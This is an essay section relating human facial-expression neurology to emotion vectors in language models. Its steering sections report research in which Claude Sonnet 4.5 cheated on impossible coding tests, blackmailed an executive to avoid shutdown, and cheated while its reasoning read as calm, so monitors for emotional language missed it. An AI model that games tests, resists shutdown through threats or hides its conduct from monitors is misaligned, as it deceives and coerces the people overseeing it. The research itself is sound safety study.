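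Suppose the text so far is "My dog died this morning and I feel", and the only possible next tokens are "sad" and "fine". An attention head that reads "died" adds 2 to the score of "sad", and a feed-forward network adds 1. "Fine" gets a score of 2 because it often follows "I feel". Softmax raises e, about 2.72, to the power of each score and gives each token its share of the total, so "sad" gets 20.1 out of 27.5, or 73 percent. The contributions can be added because the final state is the last token's starting list plus the output of every component in every layer (*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, 2023).

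A direction in the running state is a pattern across all its numbers, and the state can contain more or less of it. An emotion vector is a direction that stands for an emotion concept, such as desperation. Researchers can steer the model by adding or subtracting such a direction while the model runs, or they can remove the direction completely.

### The final step and the facial nucleus

A language model's final step resembles the facial nucleus because everything the model computes has to pass through it to affect the text. Damage to that step would spoil both angry and calm sentences, so, like damage to the nucleus, it could not show whether the pathways leading there are separate.

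Two bundles of fibres in the brainstem can run side by side without exchanging signals, but a language model has no such bundles. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a model's components can communicate across layers and tokens only through the residual stream, so every later component can read whatever an earlier one has added. Two routes could still be separate in practice if the components behind one kind of display ignored what the components behind the other had added. The model's design doesn't settle whether they do, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

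### Instructed and evoked display

In a language model, the nearest equivalents of posed and spontaneous facial movement are two kinds of emotional wording. Instructed display is wording the model produces because of an instruction in its prompt, as when a user asks for a complaint letter from a furious customer. Evoked display is wording that a situation brings out without such an instruction.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined training transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. The transcripts contain both requested and unrequested expressions of emotion. Emotion vectors were mostly active where the task called for emotion, such as playing a character, or where the model was reading about a happy or distressing situation. But when the model was told to make a certain user a moderator and its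 search didn't find that user, it wrote "Oh no!", though nobody had asked it to express dismay.

Sofroniew and colleagues stress that such wording does not show that the model feels anything. Neither kind of display is leakage by itself, because leakage also requires something the model is supposed to hide.

The line between instructed and evoked displays is not always clear. A user who writes that her dog has died more or less invites sympathy without asking for it, much as a doctor's joke invites a polite smile. Leaving out the instruction doesn't produce a neutral baseline either. The models in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) defaulted to a professional tone that held back negative emotions, so something like a display rule already shapes an evoked display.

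Unlike a doctor at the bedside, researchers can match the strength of the two displays by adjusting the instruction until judges who haven't seen the prompts rate both sets of replies as equally emotional. They can also measure the probability the model gives to a fixed sentence, such as "I can't believe he did this", after an instruction and after an upsetting story.

### Where a split might lie

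Separate components in a language model would be the closest counterpart to separate nerve fibres. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traces emotional expression to particular attention heads and to neurons, the units inside the feed-forward networks. Researchers could trace instructed anger and evoked anger in this way and count the components they share. A small overlap would be a reason to suspect two routes.

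The two kinds of anger might instead push the running state in different directions. Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar separation between speakers, with the model representing the current speaker's emotions and the other person's along nearly unrelated directions. But the method researchers use to find directions can also make them differ. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) uses passages that describe emotions in the third person, because role-play and first-person writing can shift the direction. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), directions taken while a model wrote distinguished emotions better than directions taken while it read. An experiment that compared a model writing an angry letter with a model reading a sad message would therefore find two directions even if instructed and evoked display worked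 identically.

Another possible split is between habits from the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. In post-training, developers teach it to answer as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. Evoked display might be a habit from pretraining that post-training only partly holds back, somewhat as the voluntary pathway restrains laughter in Wilson's explanation. However, both stages adjust the same numbers inside the model, so habits from one stage need not be stored separately from habits from the other. Instructed display also draws on pretraining, where the model learned what furious letters look like. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, compares the model to a method actor. If the assistant is itself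 a role, evoked display is also a kind of acting, and it may differ from instructed display only in that training, rather than the prompt, assigned the role.

Many models write out reasoning before their final answer, and an emotion might appear in the reasoning but not the answer. In a test scenario that Sofroniew and colleagues used, the model's reasoning was urgent and the email it then sent was carefully worded. This looks like a person who panics privately and speaks calmly. But the same layers and the same final step produce both texts, and the reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model writes the answer. The split would be between two audiences within a single pathway.

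Finally, a model might be able to report only some of its internal content. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) argues that models can monitor some of their own internal activity. Researchers can test this for emotion by steering a model towards sadness and asking how it feels. A sad answer is weak evidence of monitoring, though, because the steering also makes sad words more probable whatever the question. Even a reliable report would not identify a pathway, because people can usually say that they are amused whether they are laughing at a joke or posing a grin for a friend.

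### The test borrowed from neurology

A double dissociation in a model would need one intervention that removes instructed display and spares evoked display, and another that does the reverse. Each intervention could remove a direction or switch off a group of components. The numbers in the table are invented and give the percentage of replies that judges rate as emotional.

| Intervention | Instructed display | Evoked display |
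|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| Remove A | 10 | 78 |
| Remove B | 76 | 12 |
| Remove C | 30 | 32 |

A and B together make a double dissociation. C is shared by both kinds of display, like the facial nucleus. Finding only A and C would not show that evoked display has its own route.

Changes that harm one ability more than another are easy to find. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), removing emotional keywords from the text made models worse at naming an emotion but not at detecting that one was present. This may only mean that naming is harder. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025), switching off units one at a time harmed the repetition of invented words more than that of real words, so its researchers claimed only a single dissociation.

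Even a double dissociation could mislead. A deaf person cannot follow a spoken request to grin but may laugh at a silent comedy, and a blind person may do the opposite. This double dissociation comes from differences in the senses, not in the routes to the face. Similarly, a model has to process an instruction to follow it and a sad story to respond to it. Removing A may only have stopped the model from using instructions, and removing B may only have stopped it from recognizing sad situations. Researchers would therefore need to check that the model without A still follows other instructions, such as to answer in French, and that the model without B can still say whether a character in a story is sad. Doctors rarely face this problem, because a patient whose mouth droops on one side when asked to smile has clearly understood the request.

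Researchers also need to remove random directions or components of the same size, to see how much any removal of that size disturbs the text. They should look for A and B with one set of prompts and test them with another, because otherwise they may pick out something that only happened to separate the first set.

A negative result is hard to interpret because models often do the same job in several places. If removing a direction changes nothing, the model may not have used it, or another part may have compensated. Patients' brains can also reorganize, but that takes time, whereas a model's redundant parts are already in place.

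Researchers have already borrowed this approach from the study of stroke. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that damage to attention and damage to feed-forward networks cause different language problems, but warns against equating either component with an area of the human brain.

### Why two directions are not two pathways

Shi uses the term "double dissociation" for something weaker than its neurological sense, which requires selective losses. She found one direction that tracked whether a moral question was about rules or consequences, and another that tracked whether the right answer was to permit or forbid the action. The two were almost uncorrelated, but removing them had no selective effect on the models' judgements, and Shi does not claim that the models need them.

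Finding uncorrelated directions for instructed and evoked anger would not be enough to show that a language model has two pathways. A singer can vary pitch and loudness independently, though both come from the same breath and vocal cords. Likewise, the two kinds of anger could have uncorrelated directions even if the same components write both and the same components read both.

Finding two directions at right angles is also weak evidence of two pathways. Cosine similarity is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical directions. For two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, it is typically about 0.016 in size, so nearly all pairs are close to a right angle. Even directions at right angles can affect each other, because later layers may combine them. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such directions are not necessarily independent when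 researchers alter one of them.

A language model could test the claim that leakage requires two pathways, since a model that had no split and still leaked would refute it. This follows the approach of *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026), which takes a part that a model is known to lack and predicts what follows for people. The paper does not rely on comparing a model's internal activity with recordings from human brains, because similar activity cannot show whether stages of processing are separable. It is hard to show that a model has no split, however, because training could have divided its components into separate routes that its design does not show.

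### Where the comparison with a face fails

A person can say "I'm fine" while her brow shows fear, but in a model that produces only text, fear can appear only in the words. The closest human counterpart to emotional leakage in such a model is therefore a slip of the tongue.

A face also belongs to one person, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same emotion vectors serve the assistant, the user and characters in stories, so activity in the "angry" vector doesn't show whose anger it concerns. They also found no sign of a lasting emotional state. The vectors seemed to track whichever emotion mattered for the next few words, and the model could draw on earlier text when needed. Someone who hides grief through a dinner party holds back the same feeling all evening. A model might have no lasting feeling to hold back, although Sofroniew and colleagues note that their methods could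 have missed one.

"Instructed" is narrower than "posed", because people can also decide to pose a smile without being asked. It is not clear what would count as such a decision in a model.

A smile can escape when the command to suppress it comes too late, and language models have a rough counterpart to this. A component in layer 5 cannot react to something that layer 20 adds, so emotional content that arises in late layers may face little suppression before the final step. Once the model has drawn a token, it cannot take it back.

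Because a language model samples each token from a probability distribution, it can show emotion in a way a face cannot. A model can make an emotional word very improbable at every step and still produce it eventually, whereas a smile held below the visible threshold is never seen. If "WAIT" had a 1 percent chance of appearing at each step, it would appear at least once in about 95 percent of 300-token replies.

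## Experiments on emotion representations in language models

Researchers have begun to locate emotion concepts inside language models and alter them while the models run, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their results bear on most of the places where instructed and evoked display might split, though they did not set out to compare the two.

### From stories to emotion vectors

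The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a student whose scholarship application fails, for a total of about 205,000 stories. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what the characters did, said and thought. In one story about desperation, a man whose rent cheque has bounced carries his games console and headphones to a pawn shop.

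The researchers then recorded the model's running state as it processed each story, starting at the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should be clear. To get each emotion's vector, they averaged the states over all the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. For example, if the state were two numbers that averaged (5, 3) for anger and (4, 1) for all the emotions, the "angry" vector would be (1, 2). To clean the vectors, they generated dialogues with no emotional content and removed the main patterns of variation in those dialogues from the vectors.

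The vectors responded to situations as well as emotional words. A message about a dog that had died that morning activated the "sad" vector without naming the emotion. In another test, a user wrote that he felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. The user was cheerful in both versions, so the difference came from the danger and not his mood.

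Activity at the last token before the model's reply predicted the reply's emotional tone (a correlation of 0.87) better than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59). This result comes from only eight messages, with the replies cut off after 20 tokens. In macaques, activity in the face areas likewise indicated a gesture before the face moved.

### Do instructed and evoked emotion use different directions?

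The stories are instructed display, because the prompt told the model which emotion to write. The messages about the dog and the Tylenol contained no such instruction, yet they activated the vectors derived from the stories. This should not have happened if instructed and evoked emotion used unrelated directions.

That counts against a complete split between directions but not against a partial one. The researchers made all their emotion vectors from text that a model wrote on request, so they would have missed any direction that only evoked display uses.

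The model's separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other person's are not tied to particular characters. Replacing the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced almost the same vectors. When the user had only said hello, adding the vector for the speaker's own fear made the model write that it needed help, adding the vector for the other person's fear made it write reassurance, and adding the vector for the other person's anger made it apologize.

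A model's apology may therefore come from its representation of an angry user. Taking the apology as a sign of guilt inside the model would be the same mistake as concluding that C.B. is amused because he laughs.

### A probe for hidden emotion

Emotion vectors track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, so they may miss an emotion that a speaker has but does not show. To look for hidden emotions, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to pick one of 15 emotions. In each training text, a short introduction stated how a character felt, and the character then spoke or wrote something. Random guessing would be right 6.7 percent of the time.

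| What the character does | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shows the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story about characters with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's different emotion | 82.6% |

The probe did slightly better on hidden emotion than on shown emotion, but Sofroniew and colleagues doubt that it was detecting a feeling that the model tracked separately from the character's words. When they ran the probe over a large collection of ordinary documents, its activity was very low throughout, and the passages that activated it most contained little recognizable emotion. They suspect that it had learned quirks of the texts it was trained on. They think that if the model does keep track of a character's lasting emotion, it may do so in a form that a simple probe can't read, or it may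 look the emotion up in the earlier text when needed.

The way the researchers made the texts is another reason for caution. Every introduction named the character's emotion, so the probe may have detected only that the model had recently read the word. The neutral conversations are a useful comparison because the researchers added introductions to existing conversations, whose wording could not carry any trace of the emotion. Accuracy on these fell to 38.6 percent, which is still nearly six times chance. In the texts with a hidden emotion, the model that wrote the character's lines knew the emotion and may have left hints despite instructions not to. Part of the gap between 38.6 and 76.0 percent could therefore be leakage into the wording.

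### Emotions that a speaker denies

The hidden-emotion texts yielded a second set of vectors. The researchers paired each of the 15 hidden emotions with each of the other 14 as the displayed emotion and generated 100 dialogues for every pair, or 21,000 in all. In one dialogue, Cameron has lost a promotion that was supposed to help with mounting medical bills. He is privately desperate but calmly tells a colleague that the person who got the job is a good fit.

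The vectors for hidden emotions pointed in quite different directions from the story vectors for the same emotions. On ordinary documents, the vector for hidden anger was most active where people said things like "I am not angry" in situations that would make most people angry. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that these vectors represent an emotion that the context implies but the speaker does not express, and called them emotion deflection vectors. The vectors for hidden positive emotions were harder to interpret, perhaps because people rarely have reason to hide happiness.

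Steering toward deflected sadness had a different effect from steering away from sadness. In one scene, David is grieving for his grandmother and a friend offers help. Without steering, the model had him answer that he felt lost without her. When the researchers added the vector for deflected sadness, he answered that he was fine and just needed to be alone, as a man concealing grief might. When they instead subtracted the ordinary "sad" vector, he said that he was glad to see his friend and really excited, as if he had no grief.

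The anger deflection vector was also active when users insulted the model and it replied calmly, while the ordinary "angry" vector was not. When users described an injustice, such as a man who ran over a dog and laughed, the model openly disapproved and the deflection vector was inactive. The deflection vectors also responded to strong praise, which remains unexplained.

Sofroniew and colleagues reject the interpretation that the insulted model was angry underneath, partly because adding deflection vectors had little or no effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario. They reason that a vector for inner anger should have increased blackmail. The results for the ordinary "angry" vector weaken this argument. Blackmail peaked when that vector was added at a low strength, and at a high strength the model exposed its target's secret to the whole company, which left it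 nothing to threaten him with.

Deflection vectors are the closest thing in the model to what Ekman and Friesen called inhibition and simulation. Their activity is not leakage, though, because nobody who reads the reply can see it. Researchers find it by looking inside the model, which is more like scanning a liar's brain than watching his face.

### Desperation without desperate words

Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. A model can report that the tests are impossible, or it can cheat by writing code that passes them without doing the task. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

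In one task, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within a time limit. The fastest method that works on any list took about 0.0005 seconds for the longest list, and the limit was 0.0001 seconds. All the test lists were evenly spaced, like 1, 2, 3, 4, and a formula gives the total of such a list almost instantly. In one run, the model's code checked ten of the numbers and, if they fitted the pattern, applied the formula. The code would give the wrong total for a list that broke the pattern only at places it had not checked.

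The researchers steered the model with the "desperate" and "calm" vectors. Steering strength was relative to the typical length of the running state, so a strength of 0.05 added a vector one twentieth that length. They used the same two vectors in the blackmail scenario, where an email assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair.

| Steering | Cheating on seven coding tasks (strength 0.1) | Cheating on the list task (strength 0.05) | Blackmail (strength 0.05) |
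|---|---|---|---|
| Towards "desperate" | About 70% | 100% | 72% |
| Against "desperate" | About 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | About 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Against "calm" | About 65% | 100% | 66% |

The rise from 5 to 70 percent is between a model pushed away from desperation and one pushed towards it. Without either push, the model cheated on the list task 30 percent of the time and blackmailed 22 percent of the time. The blackmail figures come from an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the released version recognized too often that it was in a test.

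Steering against "calm" left obvious traces in the text. The model interrupted itself in capitals, asked whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebrated when the tests passed. These traces increased with steering strength. Steering towards "desperate" caused about as much cheating, but in some transcripts the reasoning read as composed and methodical throughout. Monitoring for emotional language would have missed the cheating in those transcripts.

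The representation of an emotion changed the model's behavior without producing a display of that emotion. This is roughly the reverse of what happened to Sperli's patient, who laughed under electrical stimulation without feeling amused.

Nobody had asked the model to hide anything, so the composed transcripts are not cases of successful concealment. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector at the same strength of 0.05 did change the wording, making the model's reasoning frantic. The difference may come from the kind of text, since reasoning about code rarely contains emotional language, even under pressure.

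One intervention increased cheating without changing the model's emotional wording, and another changed both, which suggests that conduct and emotional wording can vary separately. A double dissociation would also need an intervention that made the wording emotional without increasing cheating. Even then, the evidence would show that wording is separable from conduct, but not that instructed wording is separable from evoked wording.

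### Panic in the reasoning and in the email

The blackmail scenario is also relevant to the possible split between a model's reasoning and its final answer. Steering against "calm" removed much of the difference in tone between the urgent reasoning and the guarded email. In one transcript, the model reasoned that it must not let anyone see it panicking and must seem to be doing its normal job, but its email threatened the executive in capital letters and gave him three minutes.

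This transcript is the most like leakage of any in the paper, since it contains both an intention to hide panic and text full of panic. But the model was trying to look normal to everyone except the man it was threatening, and it had no reason to hide its desperation from him. The transcript also comes from a single run that the researchers chose to illustrate an extreme.

The steering result weighs against separate routes for reasoning and answer. If emotion did not reach the route that produced the email, changing one vector throughout the model should have altered the reasoning and left the email polite. The guarded tone looks more like a habit that holds under ordinary conditions but breaks down under strong steering, much as strong emotions were harder to hide than mild ones in ten Brinke and Porter's experiments.

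### What the model writes about its own state

The researchers also tested how steering affects self-description. When the model completed a sentence about how a man in a story felt, its answer matched the emotion of the vector they had added. Steering towards "surprised", for example, led the model to describe the man as confused and disoriented.

When the model was asked how it felt, its replies matched the added emotion less closely. The added vector made the corresponding emotion word more probable as the next word, but the model often wrote something else in its full reply. With "happy" added, it wrote that it was content and energized, but with "angry" added, it wrote that it was functioning properly and did not know whether it had feelings.

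Post-training may have taught the model to describe itself cautiously, and this habit may compete with the added emotion, much as a display rule would. Alternatively, the model may have little access to the change the researchers made. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't settle whether a model can report only part of its internal content. It does show that a calm self-description is poor evidence that no emotion vector is active.

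None of these results shows that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that is driven by emotion representations and resembles that of a person experiencing an emotion. They do not address whether a language model can have subjective experience. They point out that human emotions involve a body, whereas the model has no heartbeat or hormones. The label "desperate" refers to a direction derived from stories about desperate people.

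### How later training changed the vectors' activity

If evoked display is a habit from pretraining that post-training holds back, the two stages should affect the model differently. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, which had been pretrained but not post-trained. They measured the same 171 vectors in both models, just before the reply to neutral and emotionally difficult questions.

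Vector activity was similar before and after post-training, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral questions and 0.67 for difficult ones. Post-training raised the activity of low-energy, inward emotions, most of all "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective". It lowered outgoing ones such as "playful" and "exuberant", and also "spiteful", which fell the most. The changes were small. "Brooding" went from −0.014 to 0.027 on a scale where 1 means the running state points exactly along the vector. The two vectors in the cheating experiment hardly changed. "Calm" rose by 0.004 and "desperate" fell by 0.006.

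The replies changed in the same direction. When a user called it the wisest AI they had ever met, the base model replied that it was flattered, while the post-trained model replied that the praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". The post-trained model still produced an evoked display, but a different one.

Post-training shifted the model's emotion representations in nearly the same way for neutral and difficult questions (a correlation of 0.90). It therefore seems to have changed the model's general manner instead of adding a restraint that operates only in upsetting situations. The shifts were also larger in later layers, which fits the idea that post-training altered the planned tone of the reply more than the model's interpretation of the question.

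These results suggest that post-training mostly reused what pretraining had built, so they give little support to a split between the two stages. But the researchers applied vectors from the post-trained model to both models, which could not reveal a direction that only the base model used.

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express emotion may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to mask them. They think this habit could spread to other kinds of deception. They did not test this prediction by training such a model, but one would be a good subject for a study of leakage.

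### Heads and neurons

A vector shows what the running state contains but not which parts of the model put it there. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* traces each of Ekman's six basic emotions to a set of neurons and attention heads, called an emotion circuit. Adjusting these circuits made a model write with a chosen emotion more accurately and expressively than steering it or asking for the emotion in the prompt.

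Asking for an emotion in the prompt produces an instructed display, so the experiment compared two ways of producing the same emotion. An instruction may also work through the circuits but drive them less strongly, just as a half-hearted grin uses the same muscles as a broad one, so the comparison doesn't show that the circuits are a separate route from the one an instruction uses.

The study groups components by emotion, not by what triggered the emotion, so it does not show whether separate components produce instructed and evoked displays. The published circuits come only from English text, and the researchers did not test whether the circuits persist after further training.

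*Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of ten open models by Tak and colleagues. They found attention heads in the middle layers that the models use to infer a person's emotion from a description of an event. Damaging these heads could produce a misleading dissociation, because the model might no longer recognize that a story is sad.

*Semantic Primes* examines whether emotions in a model break down into simpler concepts. Guilt, for example, might reduce to "I did something bad" and "I feel bad because of this". In the smallest of the four open models it studies, steering with simple concepts such as "want" and "bad" shifted the model's emotional judgements about three times as strongly as steering with the best direction based on how people appraise events. If emotion vectors are partly made of such concepts, two vectors for anger could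 differ only because one contains more of "I" and the other more of "someone". A researcher who found different directions for instructed and evoked anger would need to rule this out before calling them separate routes.

### Replication on an open model

Outsiders cannot check the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. *Gemotions*, a self-published project, repeated much of it on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. It used the same 171 emotions and 171,000 stories, but another Google model wrote the stories and Gemma only read them.

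Some of the structure appeared in both models, where emotion vectors differed mainly by whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. The second difference was roughly between high and low intensity in Claude, but between hostile emotions, such as "vindictive", and tranquil ones, such as "serene", in Gemma. Sofroniew and colleagues had said that they did not find such structure very surprising, since a simple analysis of the words themselves might also reveal it.

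The steering results were much weaker. Gemma blackmailed the executive in 86 percent of runs without steering, 89 percent with "desperate" added, 91 percent with "calm" subtracted and 82 percent with "calm" added. *Gemotions* presents the 9-point spread as showing that the vectors cause the behaviour, but chance could account for it, since each condition had only 100 runs and the standard error of the largest gap is nearly 5 points. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase. The changes were in the same direction as in the Claude results, but the experiment does not support much more than that.

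*Gemotions* reports no experiments on hidden emotion or cheating. The findings on deflection vectors and composed cheating therefore come from one model that only its developer can examine.

### Neither half of the double dissociation

No intervention in these experiments removed instructed display while sparing evoked display, or the reverse, so they show neither half of the double dissociation.

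The limited evidence suggests that instructed and evoked display share machinery, since the same kind of intervention disrupted both. When the researchers subtracted the representation of "sad", David stopped grieving in a scene whose text said he was sad, which is close to instructed display. When they subtracted "desperate", the model stopped blackmailing in a scene that pressured it without telling it to be desperate, which is closer to evoked display. But the two scenes involved different emotions, and the evidence about David is one printed reply with no count of how often it occurred.

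Other researchers have studied the two kinds of display separately. Sofroniew and colleagues cite Ishikawa and Yoshino, who had models play characters in different emotional states, which is instructed display. Soligo and colleagues studied expressions of distress in Google's Gemma and Gemini models and proposed extra training to reduce them. If models with that training could still write a despairing character on request as well as before, they would supply half of a double dissociation, having lost evoked display but kept instructed display. The other half would be a model that could no longer produce despair on request but still wrote in distress when its work kept failing.

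Researchers could test for leakage without waiting for either half. The dialogues with hidden emotions already exist, and the model that wrote them was told to leave no hints. One group of readers could see the dialogues without the introductions, along with the name of the emotion the character displays, and choose the hidden emotion from the list of 15. A second group should make the same choice after seeing only the name of the displayed emotion, because some emotions are more likely than others to be hidden behind a given display. If the first group did better, the hidden emotion would have leaked through the words.
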